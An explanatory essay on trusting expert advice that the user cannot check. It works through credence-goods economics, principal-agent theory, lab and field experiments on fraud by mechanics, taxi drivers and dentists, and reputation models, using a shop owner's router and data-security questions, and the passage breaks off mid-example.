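# Trusting expert advice that the user cannot check

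## What the user can and cannot see

People who lack the skill to solve a problem usually ask someone who has it, such as a doctor, a mechanic, an accountant or, lately, an AI system. The same lack of skill means they often cannot tell a correct answer from a mistaken one, and they have no direct way to measure how good the adviser is. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem and, where the expert also sells the repair or treatment, as a market for credence goods. Philosophers ask what it takes to trust someone. In both fields, much depends on what the person asking can see before and after acting on the advice.

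The user is the person asking for advice, and the adviser is whoever answers, human or machine. For example, the user might be a shop owner with no technical training who wants to know why the office router, the box that links the shop's computers to the internet, will not connect. The owner also wants to know whether the shop's customer records are secure, meaning that no outsider can read or copy them.

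When the shop owner asks why the internet is down, the adviser says that the cable between the router and the wall socket has failed. The owner fits a new cable and can see within minutes whether a web page loads. When the owner asks whether the shop's records are secure, the adviser says that they are, because the software encrypts them (scrambles them so that only someone with the key can read them). Nothing in the shop changes as a result. Suppose this answer is wrong, and an unencrypted backup copy sits in an online folder that anyone can open. The till still works, and a thief who copies the records leaves the originals in place, so the shop may run for years before anyone notices the mistake.

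### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

In 1973, the economist Stephen Ross described agency as one of the oldest forms of social interaction, in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. In the shop, the owner is the principal and the adviser is the agent.

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) sets out the structure in more detail. The agent chooses among several actions that affect both parties. The principal decides in advance how the agent's fee will depend on what the principal can observe. A problem arises only when there is uncertainty and the two parties have unequal information. Economists have concentrated on the case in which the principal cannot see the action and the outcome depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Because the action only shifts the probabilities of different outcomes, the principal can only partly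 infer the action from the outcome, whereas without chance the principal could work it out.

The owner of a broken router can see whether an adviser's fix worked, but this is only partial evidence of whether the adviser was careful. Suppose a careful diagnosis gets the router working nine times in ten and a lazy guess six times in ten, and the owner at first thinks the two equally likely. If the router then works, the probability that the adviser was careful rises from 50 per cent to only 60, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it stays dead, the probability falls to 20 per cent, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

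In this case, the principal cannot see the agent's *hidden action*, which is most typically effort. Arrow's example is the physician. The patient goes to the physician because the physician knows more, and for the same reason cannot check whether the physician worked as diligently as possible. An adviser's effort is mostly spent finding things out. In *Experts vs. discounters* (2009), the economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer describe a mechanic who can identify what repair a dead ignition needs, but only through effort that the customer cannot observe.

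With *hidden information*, by contrast, the agent acts on something it has observed and the principal has not. The principal may be able to watch the action and still not know whether it was the right one. For example, a technician who finds a loose plug but recommends a new router has hidden information. The owner can watch the new router being installed without learning that the old one was fine.

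Arrow's two headings do not treat ability separately. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), does, using the example of an employer who hires a worker. If the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see his effort, the problem is hidden action. If the worker knows his ability from the start and the employer does not, the problem is adverse selection, and economists call the ability the worker's "type". In another variant, neither knows the worker's ability at first, and the worker discovers it on the job. Rasmusen warns that economists do not use these labels uniformly, and Arrow thought that "moral hazard" and "adverse selection", both insurance terms, properly fit only special cases. *Hidden competence* is a plainer name for the problem of ability. It deserves separate treatment because the technician's ability affects every later answer, including the one about the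 customer records, whereas what the technician saw in this router matters only once.

### Search, experience and credence goods

A second vocabulary sorts goods by when a buyer can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's 1970 distinction between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase, but not experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, which a buyer cannot fully judge even after use.

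Economists use the term in two ways. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain, the 1973 paper gave rise to two lines of research with different definitions:

- On the first definition, buyers do not know which quality they need, but they do notice the benefit of what they get. A driver cannot say whether the car needed a new part, and can say that it now runs.
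- On the second, buyers know what they want and can see neither what they got nor any benefit from it. The standard examples are organic food, low-emission electricity, and tuna from boats that spare dolphins.

A buyer who eats a can of tuna learns how it tastes but not how the fish was caught.

The first definition is based on a simple model in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. The cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, while the expensive one cures both. The customer gets a value of *v* if the problem is cured and 0 if it is not.

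| | Customer needs the cheap treatment | Customer needs the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the cheap treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Customer gets the expensive treatment | *v* | *v* |

A customer may have a minor or a major problem and get a cheap or an expensive treatment. He is dissatisfied only when he has a major problem and gets the cheap treatment, and this is the only case in which he learns afterwards what he needed and what he got. Someone who paid for a new engine drives away in a working car whether the old engine was beyond repair or the car was only short of oil. This also separates credence goods from experience goods, because a drinker notices that a wine is better, while a customer notices no benefit from a repair beyond what the fault requires. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer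 can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. He can therefore miss overtreatment (doing more than the problem needs) and often overcharging (billing for more than the expert did), but he can notice undertreatment (doing too little).

The router question fits the first definition. The question about the records is harder than either definition allows for. Like the tuna buyer, the owner cannot see what the shop has received or any benefit from it. The owner also shares the driver's problem of not knowing what is needed, which might be encryption, better passwords or simply the deletion of an old backup.

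### Need, work, result and cause

These definitions combine several observations, and in practice a customer may be able to make some of them but not others. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic did the work. A customer who can recognise a worn part may also learn from it whether the car needed a new one. The customer finds out separately, by driving, whether the car now runs.

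A user might observe four things. The need is what was wrong and what would fix it. The work is what somebody actually did, the result is the situation afterwards, and the cause is whether the work produced that result. The shop owner's two questions compare as follows.

| | The router | The customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Hidden | Hidden |
| Work | Visible, since the owner changes the cable by hand | Mostly hidden inside software |
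| Result | Visible within minutes | Hidden, possibly for years |
| Cause | Not visible from the result alone | Hidden |

An *observable success condition* is a result that the user can recognise without expertise and that shows whether the problem is solved, such as a web page loading. The records have no such condition. Even where one exists, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer may see that a fault persists but be unable to prove it to anyone else, which matters if payment depends on whether the fault is fixed.

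A good result is also poor evidence that the work was needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a garage that changes brake shoes too early. The new shoes work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty.

### Dishonest advisers and incompetent ones

An adviser who gives a wrong answer may or may not know that it is wrong. A technician who finds a loose plug and sells the owner a new router is dishonest. A technician who misreads a settings page and sincerely reports that the software encrypts the records is incompetent, at least on this subject. Carelessness is harder to classify. An adviser may be able to find an exposed backup folder but not look for it, and presenting a guess as a finding is then a kind of dishonesty. The owner cannot tell these cases apart from the answer alone, because any of these advisers might say that the records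 are secure.

Lying and ignorance need different remedies, however. Changing an adviser's incentives may stop them from lying, but it won't give them knowledge they lack, at least not soon enough to help with the question at hand.

The economics of credence goods is mostly about experts who lie. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, diagnosis always reveals the true problem to the expert, and the only uncertainty is what the expert will do with that knowledge. In a footnote, they set aside differences in ability and unobservable effort in diagnosis because these problems seem less specific to credence goods, though they do not regard them as less important. Chiu and Karni also assume that suppliers can assess the need, and they attribute the problem to the same supplier both diagnosing and selling. Conclusions from this theory apply to an expert who makes honest mistakes only with some care.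 Rasmusen's adverse selection case assumes that a worker knows his own ability, but such an expert may not. A technician who does not realize that he misreads settings pages is not concealing anything.

Doubts about an expert's honesty also seem to spread further than doubts about competence. D'Cruz (2020), writing on distrust, suggests that doubts about competence may stay within one domain of expertise. An owner who learns that the technician is weak on data security can reasonably keep asking about cables. A lie about the router gives the owner more reason to doubt the technician's other advice, because a willingness to deceive for gain does not obviously depend on the subject.

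### Trusting and relying

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, a person who trusts others must be able to (1) accept being vulnerable to them, particularly to betrayal, (2) rely on them to be competent, and (3) rely on them to be willing to do what the person wants. An adviser fails the second requirement by being incompetent and the third by being dishonest.

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier thought it was the possibility of betrayal. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she held that someone who merely relied on another person can be disappointed but not betrayed. By the same reasoning, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. If a supervisor inspects everything the technician does,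 the owner can rely on the technician's work while thinking poorly of the technician. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, discuss a richer view, in which non-experts who trust a policy adviser expect the adviser to act as predicted and to do so because of the obligations the relationship creates.

Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this fuller sense, which Ferrario (2025) finds somewhat disheartening. Some hold that people can only rely on such a system, as they rely on a chair, because it has no goodwill to show or withhold. The shop owner doesn't need to settle this dispute. Before acting on an answer, the owner needs to know how likely it is to be right and how bad it would be if it were wrong, and those are questions about reliance whether the adviser is a person or an AI system.

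### A router that recovers by itself

Suppose now that the adviser was wrong and the old cable was sound. The internet provider had an outage, and its engineers happened to fix it while the owner was fitting the new cable, so the connection returned after the owner followed the advice.

The owner saw the work and the result, and was right about both. The problem is gone, so the success condition holds, but the owner is mistaken about the cause. A page that loads shows that the router connects, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice helped.

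Dulleck and Kerschbamer's table does not cover this customer's case. In the table, an insufficient treatment is always worth zero, so an undertreated customer always finds out. This customer got the full benefit despite an insufficient treatment. As they point out, success depends partly on chance in other models, including those of Darby and Karni and of Emons, as it does in Arrow's general account. Chance can also make good advice look bad. Emons observes that a wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Similarly, the cable might really have been broken, and the outage might still have kept the router from connecting.

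If the error affects nothing else, it costs the owner the price of a cable. The loss may be far greater if the owner believes the adviser's diagnosis was correct and therefore accepts the adviser's word about the customer records.

The owner can test whether the old cable was the cause by putting it back. If the connection holds, the cable was probably not the problem, though a loose plug the first time would produce the same result. If the connection drops and then returns with the new cable, the diagnosis has strong support. The owner can do this without expertise because the effect of each swap is visible, but the security of the records has no visible effect like this to check.

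## Repairs: what a visible result secures

A user who can recognise success can make the adviser's pay depend on it. The shop owner might tell the technician that she will pay only if a web page loads. The technician then gains nothing by leaving the router broken, even though the owner has no idea what was wrong with it. But the technician could still cheat by replacing a router that only needed a new cable, or by billing three hours for ten minutes of work.

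Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out in 2006 which kinds of cheating a visible result prevents and how prices might prevent the rest. Five years later, they and Matthias Sutter had students play the model as a game for money. Requiring sellers to solve the problem worked about as well as predicted. Proof of the work done made almost no difference, though in theory it should have worked just as well.

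### Three conditions for honest dealing

In the model, each expert first posts a price for the cheap treatment and a price for the expensive one. The customer reads the prices and decides whether to consult an expert, knowing only how likely it is that his problem is major. If he does, the expert diagnoses the problem correctly, treats him and sends a bill. Unless something prevents it, she may give him the wrong treatment or bill him for one she did not provide.

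Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts in this market will choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat, provided that three conditions hold:

1. All customers have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on a cure.
2. A customer who has received a recommendation stays with that expert for the treatment.
3. Either the expert is liable, so that she cannot give the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one, or the customer can verify her work, so that she cannot charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. Both may hold at once.

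Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that real customers are never exactly alike. An expert without competitors can profit from these differences by offering two price lists. Customers who probably have a minor problem choose the list that comes with an honest diagnosis. The rest choose a bargain price for the expensive treatment and get that treatment whether they need it or not.

It is realistic to expect a customer to stay with one expert for a gearbox fault, because a mechanic who has opened the gearbox to diagnose it might as well repair it. This is less realistic for a prescription, which a patient can take elsewhere. Customers who can leave after the diagnosis sometimes pay for two diagnoses. Some drivers, for example, first try a backyard garage that does only small repairs, then go to a certified dealer if the fault turns out to be large.

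The proof also depends on customers knowing what each treatment costs the expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this a very strong assumption, and it matters most where the customer relies on seeing the work.

### Paying for a working car, or for the part in the trunk

Suppose a customer can't see what a mechanic does but pays only if the car runs afterwards. The mechanic earns nothing if she does too little, and she has no reason to do too much. If the car needs only oil, she could install a new engine and charge for it, but she would make more by adding oil and charging the same amount, because she would save the cost of the engine. Paying only for a working car therefore rules out undertreatment and makes overtreatment pointless, but it leaves overcharging as the mechanic's best way to cheat.

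If the same customer also asks for the replaced part, the mechanic can no longer bill for an engine that she did not install. She will instead install an engine that the car does not need if she earns more from that than from an oil change. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment is a danger only where overcharging is impossible.

In theory, the right prices remove both temptations. If the expert is liable but the customer cannot see her work, the remedy is a single price for both treatments. Customers expect her to bill the higher of two prices every time, so they ignore the lower one, and she may as well post only one. With one price, she has nothing to gain by exaggerating the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care at a constant price per member. But a single price depends on liability to prevent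 undertreatment. There have been complaints that these organisations undertreat patients, and some have obtained relief from liability through government intervention.

If the customer can verify the work but the expert is not liable, a single price would serve customers badly, because the expert would earn most by giving everyone the cheap treatment. With separate prices, she provides whichever treatment has the higher *markup*, the difference between its price and its cost to her. If the markups are equal, she earns the same either way, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she then does what the customer needs. They suggest that garages come close to equal markups when they set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all jobs.

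Where both safeguards hold, the expert cannot do too little or bill for work she has not done. She then has no financial reason to do too much, provided she does not earn more on the expensive treatment than on the cheap one. Taxi fares work roughly this way. The meter records the trip and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver's remaining temptation is to take a detour. A fixed charge at the start of each ride rewards the driver for finishing quickly and finding another passenger.

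### The argument in numbers

For the 2011 experiment, Dulleck and colleagues chose numbers that make these predictions easy to test. A customer's problem is major with probability 0.5, and a cure is worth 10 points to him. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one costs her 6. She posts both prices in whole points. If they do not trade, each gets an *outside option* of 1.6 points, and a rational player will not trade for less.

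An honest seller's treatments cost 4 points on average, since half her customers need each kind. A cure is worth 10, so an honest trade creates 6 points for her and the customer to share. If they don't trade, they get 3.2 points in total.

With neither safeguard, the seller does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. The cheap treatment cures only half the customers, so it is worth 5 points on average. A customer who wants to keep at least 1.6 will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole points. The seller would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 1.6 she gets by doing nothing. Allowing fractional prices would not help, because she needs at least 3.6. Customers who would pay for an honest repair therefore don't buy one, and the market collapses.

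Liability makes the cure certain, so the treatment is now worth the full 10 points to the customer, who will pay up to 8.4, or 8 in whole points. The seller charges 8 for either treatment. Her costs average 4, so she earns 4 points and the customer keeps 2. Every customer gets the treatment he needs. If the seller has also posted a lower price, she overcharges everyone with a minor problem, but these customers expected that when they agreed to trade.

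Input verifiability leads to the prices 6 and 10 by a longer route. The two treatments differ in cost by 4 points, so the seller's behaviour depends on whether her prices differ by less than 4, more than 4 or exactly 4:

- If the difference is less than 4, she earns more on the cheap treatment and gives it to everyone. Customers will pay at most 3 for it, and she earns 1 point.
- If the difference is more than 4, she gives everyone the expensive treatment. Customers will pay at most 8, and she earns 8 − 6 = 2 points.
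- If the difference is exactly 4, she gives each customer what he needs. He expects to pay the average of the two prices, so he accepts 6 and 10, which average 8 and leave him 2 points. She earns 4 points whichever treatment she provides.

The seller therefore posts prices of 6 and 10. Customers can work this out from the prices, so they trade with her. On this reasoning the two safeguards are equally good, and either is enough for every customer to trade and get the right treatment. With both in place, the seller could just as well charge 7 and 9, or 8 for everything, because liability prevents her from exploiting a higher markup on the cheap treatment.

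### What the players did

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 undergraduates. They tested all 16 combinations of liability, input verifiability, reputation and competition being present or absent, and each student played under only one. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four customers and four sellers, and took home 14 euros on average. After each round, customers saw how many points they had made, and from this they could work out the price and whether the treatment had cured them.

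The results below are for the four conditions without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain over the outside options that the players achieved.

| | Neither safeguard | Liability only | Input verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
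| Overcharging for minor problems | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Customer's average points per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability worked as the theory predicted. Under liability alone, more than 80 per cent of the price lists that customers accepted had a top price of exactly 8. Customers paid 7.77 points on average, compared with 7.08 without any safeguard, but were still much better off. Most sellers overcharged whenever they could, but this cost customers little because the two posted prices were usually close together. Overtreatment was rare everywhere, at 6 per cent or less.

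The market did not collapse even without any safeguard. One reason is that some sellers were honest, and 27 per cent of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds although nothing forced them to. Another is that customers were too hopeful. They averaged 1 point per round when they could have had 1.6 by refusing every offer. They learned slowly from experience. In the two conditions without liability, customers traded again in the next round 57 per cent of the time after adequate treatment, and only 32 per cent of the time after undertreatment. But a customer with a minor problem cannot be undertreated, so in half the rounds he could not learn whether a seller would cheat him when his problem was serious.

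Liability was perfect in the laboratory, where a liable seller had no option to undertreat. It is weaker elsewhere, for reasons Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*. A car may run when the driver collects it and break down a few weeks later. A longer guarantee also makes the garage responsible for faults it did not cause, including those due to the driver's neglect. In medicine, a patient knows whether a headache has gone, but a court can hardly check. The figure of 80 per cent efficiency therefore applies to a visible result that nobody can dispute, and an ordinary warranty should achieve less.

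### Why seeing the work helped so little

The first reason input verifiability failed was that sellers posted the wrong prices. Only about 4 per cent of price lists had the equal markups that the theory predicts, while about 95 per cent gave sellers a higher markup on the cheap treatment. The most common list, 6 and 8, made up 38 per cent of the total when input verifiability was the only safeguard.

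At these prices, the seller earns 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. If she is honest, the customer pays 7 points on average, and each of them gains 3. If she gives everyone the cheap treatment, the customer pays 6 points for something worth 5 on average, so he loses a point by trading, even though he can verify that she provided what she charged for.

Better prices would not have solved the problem entirely. On the few occasions when sellers did post equal markups, they overtreated 40 per cent of the customers who needed only the cheap treatment. The most common of these price lists was 4 and 8, where the seller earns 2 points whichever treatment she gives. A customer with a minor problem ends up with 6 points if she treats him honestly, but only 2, the same as she does, if she gives him the expensive treatment. A seller who resents getting the smaller share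 can therefore reduce the customer's points to match her own without losing any herself.

Dulleck and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how sellers feel about their customers. Some will give up a little money to help a customer, while others will hurt one if it costs them little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a follow-up experiment designed to sort sellers by these attitudes. Fewer than a quarter behaved as the standard theory assumes.

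Liability is much less sensitive to such attitudes. A spiteful seller who must cure the customer could cheat him only by giving him a treatment he does not need. This would cost her 4 extra points and him nothing, since he pays the same bill either way. Equal markups work only if sellers who have nothing to gain from cheating choose not to cheat.

The economist Hilger offers a further explanation, in which some experts are better at minor jobs and others at major ones, and customers cannot see any expert's costs. A customer then cannot tell whether two prices carry equal markups, and an expert of one kind can profit by copying the prices of the other. In this model, full honesty breaks down even though every expert is purely self-interested. This cannot explain the 2011 experiment, because Dulleck and colleagues read all the costs aloud, but it is a serious problem for anyone looking at a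 real garage's price list.

After these results, Dulleck and colleagues somewhat ruefully rejected the advice to ask for the replaced part, which two of them had endorsed in 2006. Their evidence is strong that proof of the work does not protect a customer who cannot judge whether the work was needed. It applies less to a driver who can recognise a worn brake pad, because no customer in the experiment could learn anything about the need from seeing the treatment. Even that driver has to trust that the pad came from his own car, since, as Kerschbamer and Sutter point out, a garage could hand over a part from another car.

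### Reputation and competition

When there was neither liability nor input verifiability, the prospect of repeat business made customers trust sellers more but did not get them better treatment. In the conditions with reputation, customers could recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with them, but did not know what had happened to other customers. Trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 per cent. Undertreatment, the more harmful fraud, stayed about the same, at 53 per cent without reputation and 56 per cent with it. Dulleck and colleagues warn that a chance to build a reputation may make customers too credulous.

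They think the effect is weak because customers often cannot tell when a seller has cheated them. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found that reputation helped a great deal in experiments on experience goods, where the buyer always discovers poor quality. That earlier game is the same as this one, except that every customer has a major problem. When some customers need only the cheap treatment, a seller who always provides it will satisfy many of them, and her reputation suffers only when a customer needed more.

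Competition affected prices more than honesty. When customers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose among them, prices fell by about 2 points and more customers traded in every condition. With liability, nearly all customers traded, and when liability was the only safeguard, a customer's average gain rose from 2.12 to 4.56 points. Without liability, sellers kept undertreating. With neither safeguard, undertreatment was 73 per cent and efficiency was 13 per cent, though neither figure differs significantly from the one without competition. According to the theory, bad trades survive here because a seller who earns only 1 point per customer would rather take her outside option if she can serve one person, but not if she can serve two or more.

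Evidence from real markets is also mixed. In a field experiment by Schneider (2012), an undercover motorist told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and told others that he was about to leave town. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary, and mechanics often did too little. The prospect of a regular customer had no detectable effect on the repairs, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37 per cent. A motorist can see the fee without knowing anything about cars.

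Rasch and Waibel (2018) used undercover visits by the German automobile club and found less fraud at garages with more rivals within ten kilometres. A study of Swiss dentists found no such effect from having more dentists nearby. Neither study assigned competitors at random, so towns with many garages may differ from other towns in ways that also affect fraud.

### Taxis, computers and teeth

A taxi passenger can see whether he has reached his destination, so a driver can hardly undertreat him unnoticed. If the model is right, drivers should instead cheat on the route and the bill, and cheat more when the passenger appears to know less. Balafoutas and colleagues tested this in Athens in 2013 with 348 undercover rides. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, three passengers took separate taxis from the same stand to the same place, within minutes of each other, and recorded their routes by satellite.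 One gave only the destination, in Greek, as a local would. Another also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English.

Drivers took both kinds of stranger, Greek-speaking and English-speaking, on longer detours than the locals, and the detours made up about 5 per cent of the distance. They treated local and non-local Greek speakers alike on the fare. Tariffs are the same throughout Greece, so any Greek might know them. Drivers overcharged Greek speakers on 6 per cent of rides and English speakers on 23 per cent. Passengers were thus more exposed to fraud over whatever they seemed not to know, whether the route or the tariff. A false fare added about 3 euros on average, while a detour added less than 1 euro. Still, drivers charged 77 per cent of the foreigners correctly, though they were unlikely to meet any of them again.

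In a later study in Athens, some passengers mentioned that their employer would pay. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that drivers overcharged 37 per cent of these passengers, compared with 20 per cent of the others. These passengers knew no less than the others, but drivers expected them to care less about the price.

Computer repair shops in Austria reacted to insurance in a similar way. In the experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues (2016), undercover customers paid about 70 euros on average for a repair, but bills were more than 80 per cent higher when customers mentioned that an insurer would cover the cost. Shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for hours they had not worked. Owners can see that a computer works again, but they cannot tell from this how long the repair took. In a separate survey, repair shops mostly explained the higher bills by saying that insured customers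 worry less about the cost.

Another experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019), in Germany, suggests that customers who look up the fault beforehand can end up paying more. Some undercover customers told the repair shop nothing about the likely fault, some offered a correct guess, and some offered a wrong one. A correct guess made no difference to prices, while a wrong guess doubled them. Because online diagnoses are often wrong and a layperson cannot tell which ones, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise customers to keep quiet unless they are certain. A wrong guess also shows the shop that the customer cannot check its diagnosis, although the doubled price alone does not prove that this is why shops charged more.

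Dental patients can see less of the result. For a study by Gottschalk and colleagues (2020), one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them (28 per cent) recommended treatment anyway. Dentists did so significantly more often when he appeared to be of low social status. If he had received an unnecessary filling, the result would have given him no reason to complain.

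These studies find more overtreatment than the students' game did. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons, mainly for medicine. Doctors often cannot set their own prices, and the prices they face may favour expensive treatments. Insurers usually pay the bill, so patients have less reason to object. Using students as participants may also matter. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants, perhaps because of habits from their training.

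One apparent remedy is to buy the diagnosis from someone who will not do the work. Greiner and colleagues (2017) tested this in a laboratory game in which one doctor recommended the treatment and another provided it. Overtreatment fell by 26 per cent, but undertreatment rose by 19 per cent, and the overall gain in efficiency was small and not statistically significant. Having nothing to sell removes one reason for an adviser to exaggerate the problem, but it does not add an incentive to diagnose it correctly.

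### When the diagnosis may be wrong

Gottschalk and colleagues counted every recommendation of treatment as fraud because the patient needed none. Some of the dentists who recommended treatment may have misread what they saw. The link with social status suggests that error does not fully explain the recommendations, but the count does not separate error from fraud.

The same difficulty limits what the 2011 experiment can show about advice in general. The experiment kept the model's assumption of perfect diagnosis and so left out experts of unequal ability. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that real diagnosis is almost always imperfect. They add that an expert who is liable for doing too little, and unsure what the customer needs, has a reason to overtreat to be safe.

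With the experiment's numbers, a liable seller who charges 8 and cannot tell minor problems from major ones would bear the cost of her own ignorance. If she has to cure the problem on the first try, she must always provide the expensive treatment. She then earns 2 points instead of 4, while the customer is still cured and still gets his 2 points. If she may try the cheap treatment first and put things right at her own expense when it fails, her costs average 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points, and she earns 3.

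Bester and Dahm (2018) analyse an arrangement of this second kind, in which diagnosis takes effort and may still be wrong. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that a fixed price with a free second treatment gives the expert the right incentives as long as the customer loses nothing by waiting. But waiting does harm a shop that cannot take card payments while its router is down, or a patient whose disease is getting worse.

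Input verifiability gives the customer no such protection. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns a markup of 4 points on either treatment, so she has no reason to lie, but she also gains nothing by diagnosing correctly. If she chooses treatments by tossing a coin, she still earns 4 points per customer, and half of her customers with major problems pay 6 points for a treatment that does not cure them.

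## Learning how competent an adviser is

Customers will eventually find out that a seller chooses treatments by tossing a coin, but too late for those she fails to cure. Results reveal competence sooner when customers can see a larger difference between how good and bad advisers perform.

### What a run of good results teaches

Suppose the shop owner thinks a new technician is as likely to be competent as incompetent. Suppose also that competent technicians succeed 90 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 60 per cent, the same rates as for careful and lazy diagnoses earlier. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that the technician is competent by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Five successes in a row multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, raising them from 1 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent.

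The same technician also secures customer records. Suppose a competent technician leaves an opening for thieves in 10 per cent of shops and an incompetent one in 30 per cent, but owners hear about only one opening in ten. Owners then hear of no opening after 99 per cent of a competent technician's jobs and 97 per cent of an incompetent one's. Each job after which the owner hears of no opening multiplies the odds that the technician is competent by 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02.

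| Jobs in a row with no visible failure | Belief in competence: router repairs | Belief in competence: security jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 5 | 88% | 53% |
| 20 | over 99% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99% | 88% |

The owner learns about as much from one repaired router as from twenty security jobs with no visible problems afterwards. She would need about 100 such jobs to be as confident in the adviser as five repairs would make her. If she could see every security opening, five jobs that left none would raise her belief that the adviser is competent to 78 per cent, so most of the difference between security jobs and repairs comes from what she cannot observe.

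A router that stays dead divides the odds that a technician is competent by 4, and a theft of records divides them by 3. But an incompetent technician often leaves routers dead, while he causes a known theft in only 3 per cent of security jobs. An owner who hires him for five security jobs has an 86 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

These figures depend on how likely the owner thought it was that the technician was competent before seeing any repairs. If only one technician in ten is competent, five repaired routers raise that probability to just 46 per cent. She must also know roughly how often good and bad technicians succeed, and the jobs must be separate tests. Five routers that recovered when the same outage ended count as at most one piece of evidence. She also learns little from a visible result if the job is easy. If competent technicians fix 99 per cent of loose plugs and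 incompetent ones 97 per cent, the arithmetic is the same as for the records.

### Working to look able

So far we have assumed that the technician doesn't respond to being judged. In practice, he knows that his future income depends on the opinion the owner is forming of him. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that this concern would often be enough to make managers work hard without a bonus. Holmström (1999) built a model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* to find out when that is true.

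In the model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and at first neither they nor the manager knows his talent. They pay him in advance, so he would have no reason to work if there were only one period. When there are more periods to come, he works because high output makes him look talented and raises his later wages. Employers expect this and subtract the effort they think he is making when they judge his talent. His effort therefore doesn't mislead them, but if he worked less than they expected, he would look less talented than he is.

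The incentive fades as employers learn how talented the manager is. After each period, they update their estimate of his talent to a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest output (less expected effort). If a single output is as precise a guide to talent as their initial knowledge, the first output has a weight of 1/2 and the tenth a weight of 1/11. Eventually they know his talent almost fully, another good result barely changes their estimate, and his effort falls towards zero. In Holmström's model, Fama's conclusion holds only if talent keeps changing, so that there is always something to learn, and the manager is indifferent to risk and cares about future income as much as present income. Otherwise, reputation is a stronger incentive when talent varies more and luck affects output less. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum* (2018) corrects some of Holmström's mathematics and finds the results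 qualitatively unchanged.

In the shop, concern for reputation therefore gives a technician good reason to be careful with routers but very little reason to be careful with records, because the owner learns almost nothing from one more records job. The model leaves out the pleasure of doing a job well and contracts that tie pay to results.

Holmström's second model is about which jobs an expert wants to be judged on. Averaged over the two types of technician, the router repair has a 0.75 probability of success. Success raises the owner's belief that the technician is competent from 50 to 60 per cent, and failure cuts it to 20. On average the belief stays where it was, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. This holds for any test of ability when people update correctly. A technician who dislikes risk therefore has nothing to gain from being tested, and he will prefer work where he can blame failure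 on something else. In Holmström's version, a manager hides good investment projects because their success or failure would show whether he has talent. If he also cannot prove how promising a project is, the problem also affects managers who do not mind risk, and in one example nobody invests. Holmström notes some opposing forces; for instance, a manager who knows that his employer underrates him will want to be tested.

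### Why a reputable adviser may hide what he found

Concern for reputation can also change what an adviser says. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who gets a private signal about some fact and reports it. The fact later comes out, and an evaluator compares it with the report to judge how good the expert's information is. The expert has nothing to sell and no stake in the decision. He wants only to seem well informed, but that can be enough to keep him from reporting his signal honestly.

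Take a connection that fails every evening. In 80 per cent of such cases the cause is the cable (A), and in the rest it is the router (B). The technician runs a test that points to the right cause 70 per cent of the time, and it points to the router. The probability that the cable is at fault is still

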